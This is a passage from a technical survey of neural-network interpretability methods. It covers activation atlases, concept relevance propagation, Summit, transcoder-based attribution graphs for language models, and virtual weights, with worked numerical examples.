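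2. Use UMAP, a method for reducing many dimensions to two, to place the million recordings on a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the recordings in each cell.
4. Optimise an image to match each average, and label the cell with the class that its recordings support most, according to their average attribution.

The atlas of a middle layer, mixed4c, has animal heads in one corner. The cells below them show fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually changes to beaches and water. Text is on the opposite side, with people above it. Shading the cells by their attribution to one class gives a rough account of how the network recognises that class. For "fireboat", the highlighted cells in layer mixed4d show windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network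 presumably needs the water to tell the two apart.

An atlas can also suggest predictions to test. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the cells supporting the shark looked like a baseball, and its strongest attribution was to "baseball". They suspected that the network was using the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the classification to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

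The researchers tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended class in about 40% of photographs, or about 50% when a program selected the best corner and size. As a control, they also pasted in random noise, because a patch might work just by covering part of the original object. Successful predictions like these are much better evidence than a convincing picture. However, the researchers chose the comparisons by hand, tested only one network, and acknowledge that not every comparison leads to an effective patch.

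Averaging can hide large effects. If an activation adds 4 to a class score in half of its contexts and subtracts 4 in the other half, its average attribution is zero. Grid cell size and UMAP settings also affect what appears in an atlas. The most serious limitation for explaining a decision is that the atlases of different layers are not linked. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c and merge in mixed5b, but a reader has to find both places and guess that one led to the other.

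### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues connect layers by tracing a decision backwards. Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score to explain and shares it out among the units that produced it. If unit i contributed z_ij to the sum z_j that enters unit j, then i receives

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of j. A unit's own relevance is the total of the shares it receives from later units. Concept relevance propagation applies the same rule but passes back only the relevance that flows through chosen channels.

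In the toy network at (2, 2), passing back the output of 5 gives:

| | x1 | x2 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 12 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| Through h2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 12 | −8 | 1 | 5 |

An ordinary heat map contains only the bottom row. The other two rows show that x2 lowered the output by two routes, mostly by reducing h1. In a photograph of a northern flicker (a woodpecker), the ordinary heat map highlighted the head, as it does for almost any bird. The separate maps placed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head and two channels for dots on the body, and the dots mattered most.

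Achtibat and colleagues label a channel using the dataset examples in which it was most relevant to a class, rather than those in which it was most active. For several channels in VGG-16, the examples with the highest activation suggested that the channels detected white strokes, while those with the highest relevance showed that the network used the channels mainly for written characters.

The researchers had found those channels in a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermarked region to zero and found that the watermark had helped the classifier but had not been decisive. They then searched the dataset for other classes that used one of the channels, number 361, and found similar watermarks, some of them hard to see, in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The channel also helped to identify a puma's whiskers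 and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it might have damaged legitimate uses as well. Explaining only the classification of the safe would not have revealed the other watermarks or this risk.

The method can also draw a small graph for one prediction. For a photograph of a bee-eater, the relevance of a channel for animals on branches came from earlier channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures and colourful feathers. Each channel has the same example images for every photograph in the dataset, but the edges apply only to this one.

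Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border and another to ignore it. They showed explanations to 25 participants per method and asked whether the border had influenced the classifier's answer. With concept relevance propagation, participants recognised an influence 89 per cent of the time and correctly ruled one out 73 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM, a common type of heat map and the next best method, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. Participants nevertheless rated the concept explanations as the least clear. Participants knew which flaw to look for, so the result does not show that they would have noticed an unexpected one.

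### Summit: a graph for a whole class

Hohman and colleagues designed Summit to summarise how InceptionV1 processes all the photographs of a class. The nodes of its attribution graph are channels, displayed as feature images, and hovering over a node shows the ten image patches that activate the channel most. Summit builds the graph by counting active channels, counting strong connections, and then selecting the most important part of the result.

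For the first count, the program takes each channel's maximum activation over all positions in a photograph. It divides these maxima by their sum to get each channel's share of the layer's total. It lists channels from the largest share down until the running total passes 3 per cent, then adds one to the class's count for each listed channel. In a layer of 512 channels, the list has at most 16 channels, and it is shorter when a few channels dominate.

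This example uses a 75 per cent threshold because, with only four channels, a 3 per cent threshold would always list just one channel. The numbers are maximum activations for three imaginary photographs of tench.

| Photograph | Hands | Scales | Water | Grass | Channels listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | hands, scales |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | hands, scales |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | water, scales |
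| **Count** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | |

In the first photograph, hands have 60 per cent of the total, and adding scales brings the share to 90 per cent, which passes the threshold. Scales end up with the highest count although they never have the highest activation. This result depends on following the rule as Hohman and colleagues describe it in words, because their formula leaves out the channel that takes the total past the threshold. Under the formula, hands would still have a count of 2 and water 1, but scales would have 0. In a real layer, the two versions differ by one channel per photograph.

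The second count concerns connections. A channel in a convolutional layer is a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the layer before. Each contribution is a map, which the program obtains by sliding one slice of the filter over the earlier channel:

contribution of channel i to channel j = X_i * K_i^(j),

where X_i is the earlier channel's map of activations, K_i^(j) is the slice of filter j that applies to it, and * stands for the sliding operation. Summit takes the maximum of this map as the influence of i on j. If the activations along a row are 0, 2, 1 and the slice is (3, −1), the contributions are −2 and 5, so the influence is 5. For each channel j, the program keeps the five earlier channels with the most influence on that photograph and adds one to the count for each of those edges. Some paths inside InceptionV1 pass through an extra inner layer, and for these the program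 takes the smaller of the two counts along the path.

Over all the photographs of a class, this produces a graph with a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges. To reduce it, Summit uses personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Each iteration updates the nodes' scores p by

p ← αMp + (1 − α)v.

The matrix M moves each node's score along its edges in proportion to their counts, v represents the activation counts, and α sets the balance between the two. The program first divides each layer's activation counts by the largest count in that layer to make the layers comparable. A channel therefore scores highly if many photographs activate it, or if it connects strongly to other high-scoring channels. After 100 iterations, the program selects channels in each layer, starting with the highest-scoring, until they hold 7.5 per cent of that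 layer's total score. PageRank takes about 30 seconds per class. On a workstation with eight graphics processors, the researchers produced the graphs for all 1,000 classes in less than a day.

The graph for tench contains no fish or water channels in the early layers, but many for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish and scales first appear in mixed4d, and they respond to the body of the fish rather than its eyes, face or fins. One of the later nodes is the "hands holding fish" channel. The researchers looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people are reluctant to hold because of its venomous spines. Its graph has no channels for people, few for parts of fish, and many for stripes and quills.

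Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses its people detectors to classify tench. The comparison with the lionfish makes this plausible, but it shows only that the channels respond to what is in the photographs. Summit records which channels are active on photographs labelled "tench", but it doesn't measure how each channel affects the class score. The active channels can therefore include some that lower the tench score, as h2 lowers y in the toy network. A more direct test would be to set the "hands holding fish" channel to zero, or cover the hands in the photographs, and then measure the tench score.

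The edges have a similar problem with signs. In the earlier example, replacing the slice (3, −1) with (−3, −1) gives contributions of −2 and −7. The maximum is −2, so a connection that strongly suppresses the later channel gets a low influence and has almost no chance of reaching the top five. Counting also discards magnitudes. In the table, hands have a higher average activation than scales (3.7 compared with 3) but a lower count. Similarly, an edge that barely makes the top five counts as much as one that dominates the sum.

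The researchers also removed five channels by hand, including one that responds to the frame of the image. These channels were highly active for every class and made the graphs harder to interpret. Removing them is reasonable for a summary of what distinguishes the classes, but the network still uses them.

### From channels to concepts

More recent graphs usually replace channels with groups or directions that are easier to interpret. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) object to using single channels as nodes because superposition means one channel can represent several concepts. Their program divides the photographs of a class into regions that the network represents similarly, then clusters these regions separately in each layer. Each cluster is a node, and an edge measures whether a small step towards the earlier concept brings the activations closer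 to the later one. In the graph for "tow truck", wheels and asphalt combine into "wheel on the road", and the final layer relies on the background as well as the truck.

Unlike Summit's graph, this one includes the class score. Kowal and colleagues found that concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to go with higher class scores. This supports the edges on average but doesn't confirm any particular edge. *NeurFlow* (2025) also explains one class at a time, using groups of important neurons as nodes. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from a single image and finds a separate circuit, or connected group of neurons, for each concept in it.

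Much recent work tests the edges of concept graphs. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, built these graphs for ResNet50 using integrated gradients, which average the gradient while the activations rise together from zero to their actual values. For y = ab, a and b each get half the credit, and the total is correct. They then removed the earlier concepts one by one, in order of estimated importance, and measured how well the result still matched a later concept. Over 100 images, the match fell fastest when integrated gradients ranked the concepts.

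When the concepts were added back with only the positive connections, the match was sometimes better than with all the connections, and it returned to normal once the negative ones were restored. This matters for Summit because a graph without inhibitory connections would misrepresent how ResNet50 forms its concepts.

Kim, Han and Kwak used their graphs to diagnose individual errors. In one photograph, which the network labelled "boxer" instead of "tiger cat", features in the upper half led to "boxer" and features in the lower half led to the correct label. However, the graph's nodes leave out some of what the network computes. Clustering reproduced ResNet50's activations better than sparse autoencoders, a common source of learned features, in most of the layers they compared, but the remaining error was between 37 and 69 per cent of the size of the original activation.

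For vision transformers, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use learned features of the residual stream as nodes. They estimate the importance of the edge from feature u to feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀),

where m is the class score relative to the average score of all classes, and u₀ is the feature's median activation. In the toy network at (2, 2), with y as the score and 1 as the reference value for both inputs, the edge from x1 to h1 has an importance of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The edge from x2 to h1 has an importance of −3, so this method keeps the sign.

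The researchers tested the resulting circuits on 1,500 images. The figures below are for a standard vision transformer and are percentages averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit | Class score recovered | Effect on later features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features, full method | 94.1 | 54.5 |
| Learned features, chosen at random | 30.2 | 35.6 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | not measured |

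The paper calls the first measure faithfulness, although it compares only outputs. In the second, a perturbation test, the researchers switched off features in one layer and recorded how much the activations of the circuit's later features fell. The advantage over random circuits is much smaller on this test.

One circuit traces how the transformer recognises a Granny Smith apple. The early layers respond to the colour green, layer 6 responds to round shapes, and layer 9 has a feature specific to Granny Smiths. Another circuit, for a freight car, included a feature for graffiti, which is common on freight cars in the training photographs. Kim, Kim and colleagues looked for such misleading features in seven classes, using a circuit from only one image per class, and switched them off. The network's average score for distinguishing real members of a class from images that contained only the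 misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 would be perfect). Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. A method that analyses all the training images of each class scored 0.917 on the same test.

The edits suggest that the transformer used the features in the circuits, at least in these seven classes, and that a feature found in one image can matter across a class. The circuits show less about how information moves between positions, because they average each feature over the image and account for the attention and MLP layers only indirectly, through gradients. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) represents the MLP layers explicitly. It replaces those in Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images and text, with transcoders and draws a separate graph for each prompt.

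## How attribution graphs trace one prompt through a language model

Circuit tracing, the method behind the per-prompt graphs of Gemma 3 4B, produces an attribution graph of how a language model arrived at one next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*. Their graphs use learned features in place of MLP neurons. Most of the method consists of making the connections between these features linear, so that a program can calculate each connection exactly.

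### Training a cross-layer transcoder

MLP layers are hard to trace through because their neurons are nonlinear, which makes the effect of one input depend on the others. In the toy network, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 6 to y when x2 is 0, but nothing when x2 is 3.

A transcoder is a sparse model that researchers train to reproduce what an MLP layer outputs from what it receives. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, does this for all the layers together. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the encoder and decoder are

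a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ,

where x_ℓ is the residual stream, a_ℓ lists the activations of the layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the true MLP output y_ℓ. The matrix E_ℓ holds an encoder vector for each feature, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the decoder vectors through which layer k's features write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise.

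Training minimises a loss with two parts, one for reconstruction error and one for the number of active features:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i}).

Here d_{ℓ,i} is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, λ sets the weight of the second part, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, reaching 0.46 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 and 0.999 at 4. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Because the formula includes the length of d_{ℓ,i}, halving a feature's activations and doubling its decoder vectors does not reduce the penalty.

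The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on a given token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

### From a replacement model to a single prompt

Swapping a model's MLP layers for the CLT's reconstructions produces a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers and runs on any prompt, but its errors accumulate because an imperfect reconstruction at one layer gives later layers inputs that the CLT was not trained on. The best replacement for the research model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

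To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors in a local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out the same construction for the Qwen-3 models:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the denominators in its normalisation steps.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction.
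3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. If the true output is (4, 1) and the reconstruction is (3.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).
4. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

The local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as the original model on this prompt. But the match comes partly from the error terms, so it doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it further away. The toy network's formula, 6x1 − 3x2, has the same limitation.

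Freezing removes the nonlinear steps that remain between features. For example, normalisation commonly divides a vector by the square root of its mean square. For (1, 7), the denominator is 5 and the result is (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the vector doubles the denominator, so the result stays the same. With the denominator frozen at 5, doubling the vector doubles the result, as linearity requires.

Similarly, an attention head multiplies the information it copies from each token by an attention weight, which depends on a softmax over all the query–key scores. Changing one token's vector can therefore change every weight. Fixing the weights makes the head's output a linear function of the information it copies, but the graph then can't show why the head attended to those tokens.

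### Calculating an edge

The graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings (the vectors that start each residual stream), the active features, the error terms, and the logits (scores) of the most likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions counts as two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't explain where the error came from.

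If s is a feature and t is a later feature or a logit, then

edge from s to t = a_s × w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} is a virtual path weight, which says how much each unit of activation adds to t. The formula for this weight is

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s→ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t.

The sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads. At layer ℓ, s writes the vector d_{s→ℓ}, t reads with the vector e_t, and J_{ℓ→t} adds up all the paths from layer ℓ to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

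Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on an early word and the target is on the last token. One head attends from the last token to the word with a weight of 0.5. The head transforms what the feature wrote, and the result has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector, so this route contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If a route through another head contributes −0.1, the virtual path weight is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the edge weight is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

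Because every route is linear, a feature's pre-activation, which is its value before JumpReLU, is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}.

For token embeddings and error terms, the program uses the node's vector directly instead of an activation and a decoder vector. Suppose the other edges into the target are 1.5 and −0.4, so its pre-activation is 0.8 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.9. With a threshold of 1, its activation is also 1.9. Removing the edge of 0.8 lowers both to 1.1. Removing the edge of 1.5 lowers the pre-activation to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to zero. The edges are exact contributions to the pre-activation, but they don't always equal the effect of removing a feature on the target's activation.

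One backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients, gives all the edges into a target. Hanna and Ameisen kept at most the 7,500 most influential features per graph. They included enough next tokens to cover 95 per cent of the model's probability, up to ten. Each graph took between a few seconds and about two minutes, depending on the model's size.

The features are the same on every prompt, so a researcher can use dataset examples from many texts to work out what each one responds to. The edges are specific to the prompt because they depend on its activations, attention patterns and denominators. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, a group from five organisations that replicated and extended the method, call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. To study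 connections that hold across prompts, researchers have to isolate the part of the weights that does not depend on the prompt.

Even for one prompt, a graph shows only how the model computed the number that the researcher traces back. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced the logit with the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream. Their example is a harassment report that quotes toxic language. The model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed", and a graph of that word's logit may not show how the model detected the toxicity. A graph of the probe's score traces that detection, and many of its features differed from those in the logit's graph.

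### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths, because direct edges alone would miss features that act through other features.

The program takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the one-step connections, A² the two-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

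B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model.

Suppose that in a small graph, a logit gets 0.25 of its input from feature F1 and 0.75 from feature F2. F2 gets 0.6 of its input from F1 and 0.4 from an error node. F1 gets 0.8 of its input from a token embedding and 0.2 from another error node.

| Node | Influence on the logit |
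|---|---|
| F2 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70 |
| Token embedding | 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Error node feeding F2 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 |
| Error node feeding F1 | 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

F1's direct edge accounts for little more than a third of its influence. If the graph includes several logits, the program averages the influences, weighting each logit by its token's probability.

Taking absolute values discards signs. If a feature receives edges of 5 and −5, each counts as half of its input, although they cancel out. Influence therefore measures how heavily a node is involved, and a reader has to check the original edges to see whether the node raised or lowered the output.

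The program prunes the graph by selecting nodes from the most influential down until they account for 80 per cent of the total influence. In the example, F2, F1 and the token embedding account for 2.01 out of 2.45, or 82 per cent, so the program removes both error nodes. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share by the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges up to 98 per cent of the total score. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

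Two scores measure how much of the computation the features capture. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The replacement score is the fraction of paths from token embeddings to logits that pass entirely through features, with each path weighted by its strength.
- The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, averaged over the nodes according to their influence on the output.

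In the example, all influence starts either at the token embedding (0.56) or at an error node (0.44), so the replacement score is 0.56. For completeness, the logit has a weight of 1 and no input from errors, while F1 and F2 have weights of 0.70 and 0.75 and take 0.8 and 0.6 of their input from nodes other than errors. The score is

(1 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.70 + 0.75) = 0.82.

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. It counts F2 as 60 per cent explained, whereas the replacement score excludes every path that begins with an error.

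In the example, 44 per cent of the influence on the logit starts at error nodes, but the pruned graph shows none of them, so a reader could easily mistake it for a full explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count everything they removed as error, so deleting an error node doesn't improve the score.

Lowering the threshold makes the graph smaller but less complete. On one acronym prompt, lowering it from 95 to 80 per cent reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Sparser transcoders also produce smaller graphs, but relying on sparsity alone gives worse results. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

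### Supernodes and the "DAG" acronym

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many nodes do nearly the same thing on the prompt, so researchers combine them into groups called supernodes.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. These differences do not matter here because the acronym uses only the initial D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore group them into one supernode, "Digital".

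The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. "Digital" promotes features for saying D in the first position, and "Analytics" promotes features for saying A in the second. Both paths contribute to features for saying "DA" followed by another letter. "Group" promotes features for saying G in the last position, and the paths meet at a feature for saying "DAG". Each word's supernode also has a direct edge to the logit, carried by attention heads without passing through another feature. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym that has already begun with N.

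The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed. When they reversed the activations of the other three words' supernodes one at a time, the supernodes for the corresponding initials weakened, as expected from the graph.

The strength of an edge between supernodes is a weighted average over the features in the target group. Features that receive more of their input from outside the group get more weight. Suppose a group has two features. One receives all its input from outside, half of it from "Digital". The other receives 80 per cent of its input from the first, 10 per cent from "Digital" and 10 per cent from elsewhere. The edge from "Digital" is

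(1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.43,

compared with 0.30 for a simple average. The weighting reduces the effect of features that mostly repeat what others in their group have already detected.

Supernodes are necessary partly because learned features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Larger CLTs tended to split such concepts further.

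However, grouping features depends on judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the researchers included a polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name, because it shared something relevant to the prompt with the rest of its group. They tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. Someone who already expects a certain mechanism might therefore choose groups that make it look tidier than it is.

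More recent work automates some of this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts with the smallest set of features that accounts for 95 per cent of the influence, typically 200 to 700, and groups them by concept. Its version of the graph scores gives credit only to grouped features, so ungrouped features lower the scores. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to describe each supernode from the inputs that drive it and the outputs it affects.

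### Other units for the graph

The same approach works with other units, although the calculation of the edges may change.

| Units | Models to train | Error nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT features | One covering all layers | Yes | Exact in the local replacement model |
| Per-layer transcoder features | One per layer | Yes | Exact in the local replacement model |
| MLP neurons | None | None if every neuron is kept | Depend on rules for each nonlinear step |
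| Residual-stream features | One per layer | Yes | Estimated from gradients |

A per-layer transcoder reconstructs only the MLP output at its own layer. Models often strengthen the same information at several layers, perhaps because the residual stream tends to grow and the information would otherwise become small relative to it. Per-layer transcoders represent each step with a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to features in layer 1. For one prompt about capitals, paths from input to output averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

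The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through the following layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it happens in the original model, the CLT reaches the same result by a simpler route. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give another, preliminary reason to doubt that CLTs follow the original model's computation. In CLTs for two small models, the features that relied most on cross-layer connections tended to resemble the original neurons least.

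CLTs also need more memory. A feature in a per-layer transcoder has one decoder vector, whereas a CLT feature has one for its own layer and one for each later layer. For a model with 26 layers, the CLT has 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 graphics processor, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

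They nevertheless found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders when both were trained with the same amount of compute. Lindsey and colleagues also found that CLTs had an advantage, but not a dramatic one, so per-layer transcoders are a reasonable choice for researchers with less computing power. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders for models with up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training CLTs and drawing their graphs, and can save time by storing and reusing a model's activations.

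MLP neurons are part of the original model, so they need no extra training, and a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error. But without a transcoder to bridge the MLP layers, Arora and colleagues need linear rules for the nonlinear steps inside them. Many current models use the function SiLU(x) = xσ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. The rule for SiLU holds σ(x) at its recorded value. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88, so the rule treats SiLU as multiplication by 0.88, although the function's actual slope there is 1.09. The rule divides the output correctly among its inputs, but here it understates the effect of a small change in x.

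These MLP layers also multiply pairs of numbers, which would cause the same double counting as in the earlier y = ab example. Arora and colleagues halve the gradients so that the two contributions add up to the product, but this equal split is a convention rather than a finding about the model.

The main disadvantage of using neurons as nodes is that the graph needs many of them. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that graphs built from a limited number of neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from some transcoders, but were still useful for finding relevant units.

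Kim and colleagues' residual replacement model for vision transformers directly links residual-stream features in adjacent layers. Tracing every feature at each of an image's hundreds of patches would require a separate backward pass for each pair of feature and patch. The researchers averaged over the patches instead, so they needed only one pass per feature. This made the calculation about 200 times faster, taking a few seconds per image. However, an edge doesn't show whether an MLP layer or an attention head produced the connection.

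A CLT could also make the MLP layers' contribution explicit in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares CLTs with per-layer transcoders on a vision transformer and finds that the model behaves similarly with either. Replacing only the late layers had little effect on its classifications, but performance deteriorated when the transcoders replaced every layer at every patch. The early processing of patches seems hardest to reproduce.

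## From single prompts to a map of the whole network

One way to build a global map is to pool attribution graphs from many prompts, as Hohman and colleagues pooled photographs of a class. The result would depend on the choice of prompts. Another way is to use only the part of each edge that stays the same on every prompt.

### Virtual weights

Each edge in a prompt's graph sums the contributions of paths through the residual stream and through attention heads. Only the direct path through the residual stream, which stays at one token, has a fixed strength. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight.

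A feature s with an activation of a_s adds the vector a_s d_{s→ℓ} to the stream at each layer ℓ that it writes to, and a later feature t reads the total with its encoder vector e_t. The direct contribution of s is therefore a_s V_st, where

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_{s→ℓ}) · e_t.

The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but V_st does not if we ignore the rescaling by normalisation.

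For example, if s is in layer 1 and t is in layer 4, the sum includes three decoder vectors. If these are (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, −0.5), they add up to (1.5, 0.5). If t's encoder vector is (0.4, −0.2), the virtual weight is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. When s has an activation of 2, it adds 1 to t's pre-activation on any prompt.

A table of all the virtual weights would be a wiring diagram of the replacement model, though not necessarily of the original. For 10 million features, it would have to cover up to 50 trillion pairs.

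### Why unrelated features have large weights

The table's size is a problem partly because few of its entries are close to zero. The features are in superposition in the residual stream, so their vectors overlap, and almost every feature has some connection to every later one, even when the two are never active at the same time.

For example, a network that has to copy three features to three outputs through only two dimensions can store them as three directions 120 degrees apart. The virtual weight from each feature to its own output is then 1, as it should be, and the weight to each of the other outputs is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the outputs before ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the errors. If the first two are active together, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. The −0.5 weights are not useful, but they do little harm as long as the features rarely occur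 together.

Olah and colleagues studied these interference weights in a toy model that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 per cent of the time. They trained the model twice from different random starts. The weights that did the copying were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy model with a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them.

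The researchers define interference in two ways. The first definition compares each weight with the one the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. The second depends on whether the network's loss rises when the weight is removed. A weight can count as interference under one definition but not the other, and both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

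Interference also seems to affect large language models. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 features from their 18-layer research model on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in this sample. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the features might occur together in other text.

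It is also unclear whether a global explanation should leave out interference weights. Olah and colleagues think these weights probably matter much less than the others for questions about alignment, but they aren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. If so, a map without them would omit the connections responsible for some of a model's failures.

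### Corrections that use co-activation

One cheap way to reduce interference is to record how often features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the direct contribution of feature i to feature j over many tokens, counting only tokens where j is active:

ERA = E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)] × V,

where 1(a_j > 0) is 1 if j is active and 0 otherwise. This is like averaging the direct edges of a very large number of attribution graphs. Small activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

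TWERA = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) × V.

Suppose V = 0.5 and the activations on four tokens are a_i = (2, 0, 0, 4) for the source and a_j = (1, 0, 3, 0) for the target. Both features are active together only on the first token, so E[a_i a_j] = 2/4 = 0.5. E[a_j] is 4/4 = 1, so TWERA is 0.25. ERA is also 0.25. If the target's activations were (3, 0, 1, 0) instead, ERA would stay the same but TWERA would rise to 0.75, because the source would be active where the target is strongest.

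If two features have V = 5 but are never active together, the pair scores 0, as it should. But if V = −5 and the source feature always keeps the target inactive, the two are never active together either, so the pair scores 0 and the map omits the inhibition. This loss is serious because some mechanisms, such as the one that stops Claude 3.5 Haiku from declining to answer questions about familiar people, depend on one feature keeping another inactive.

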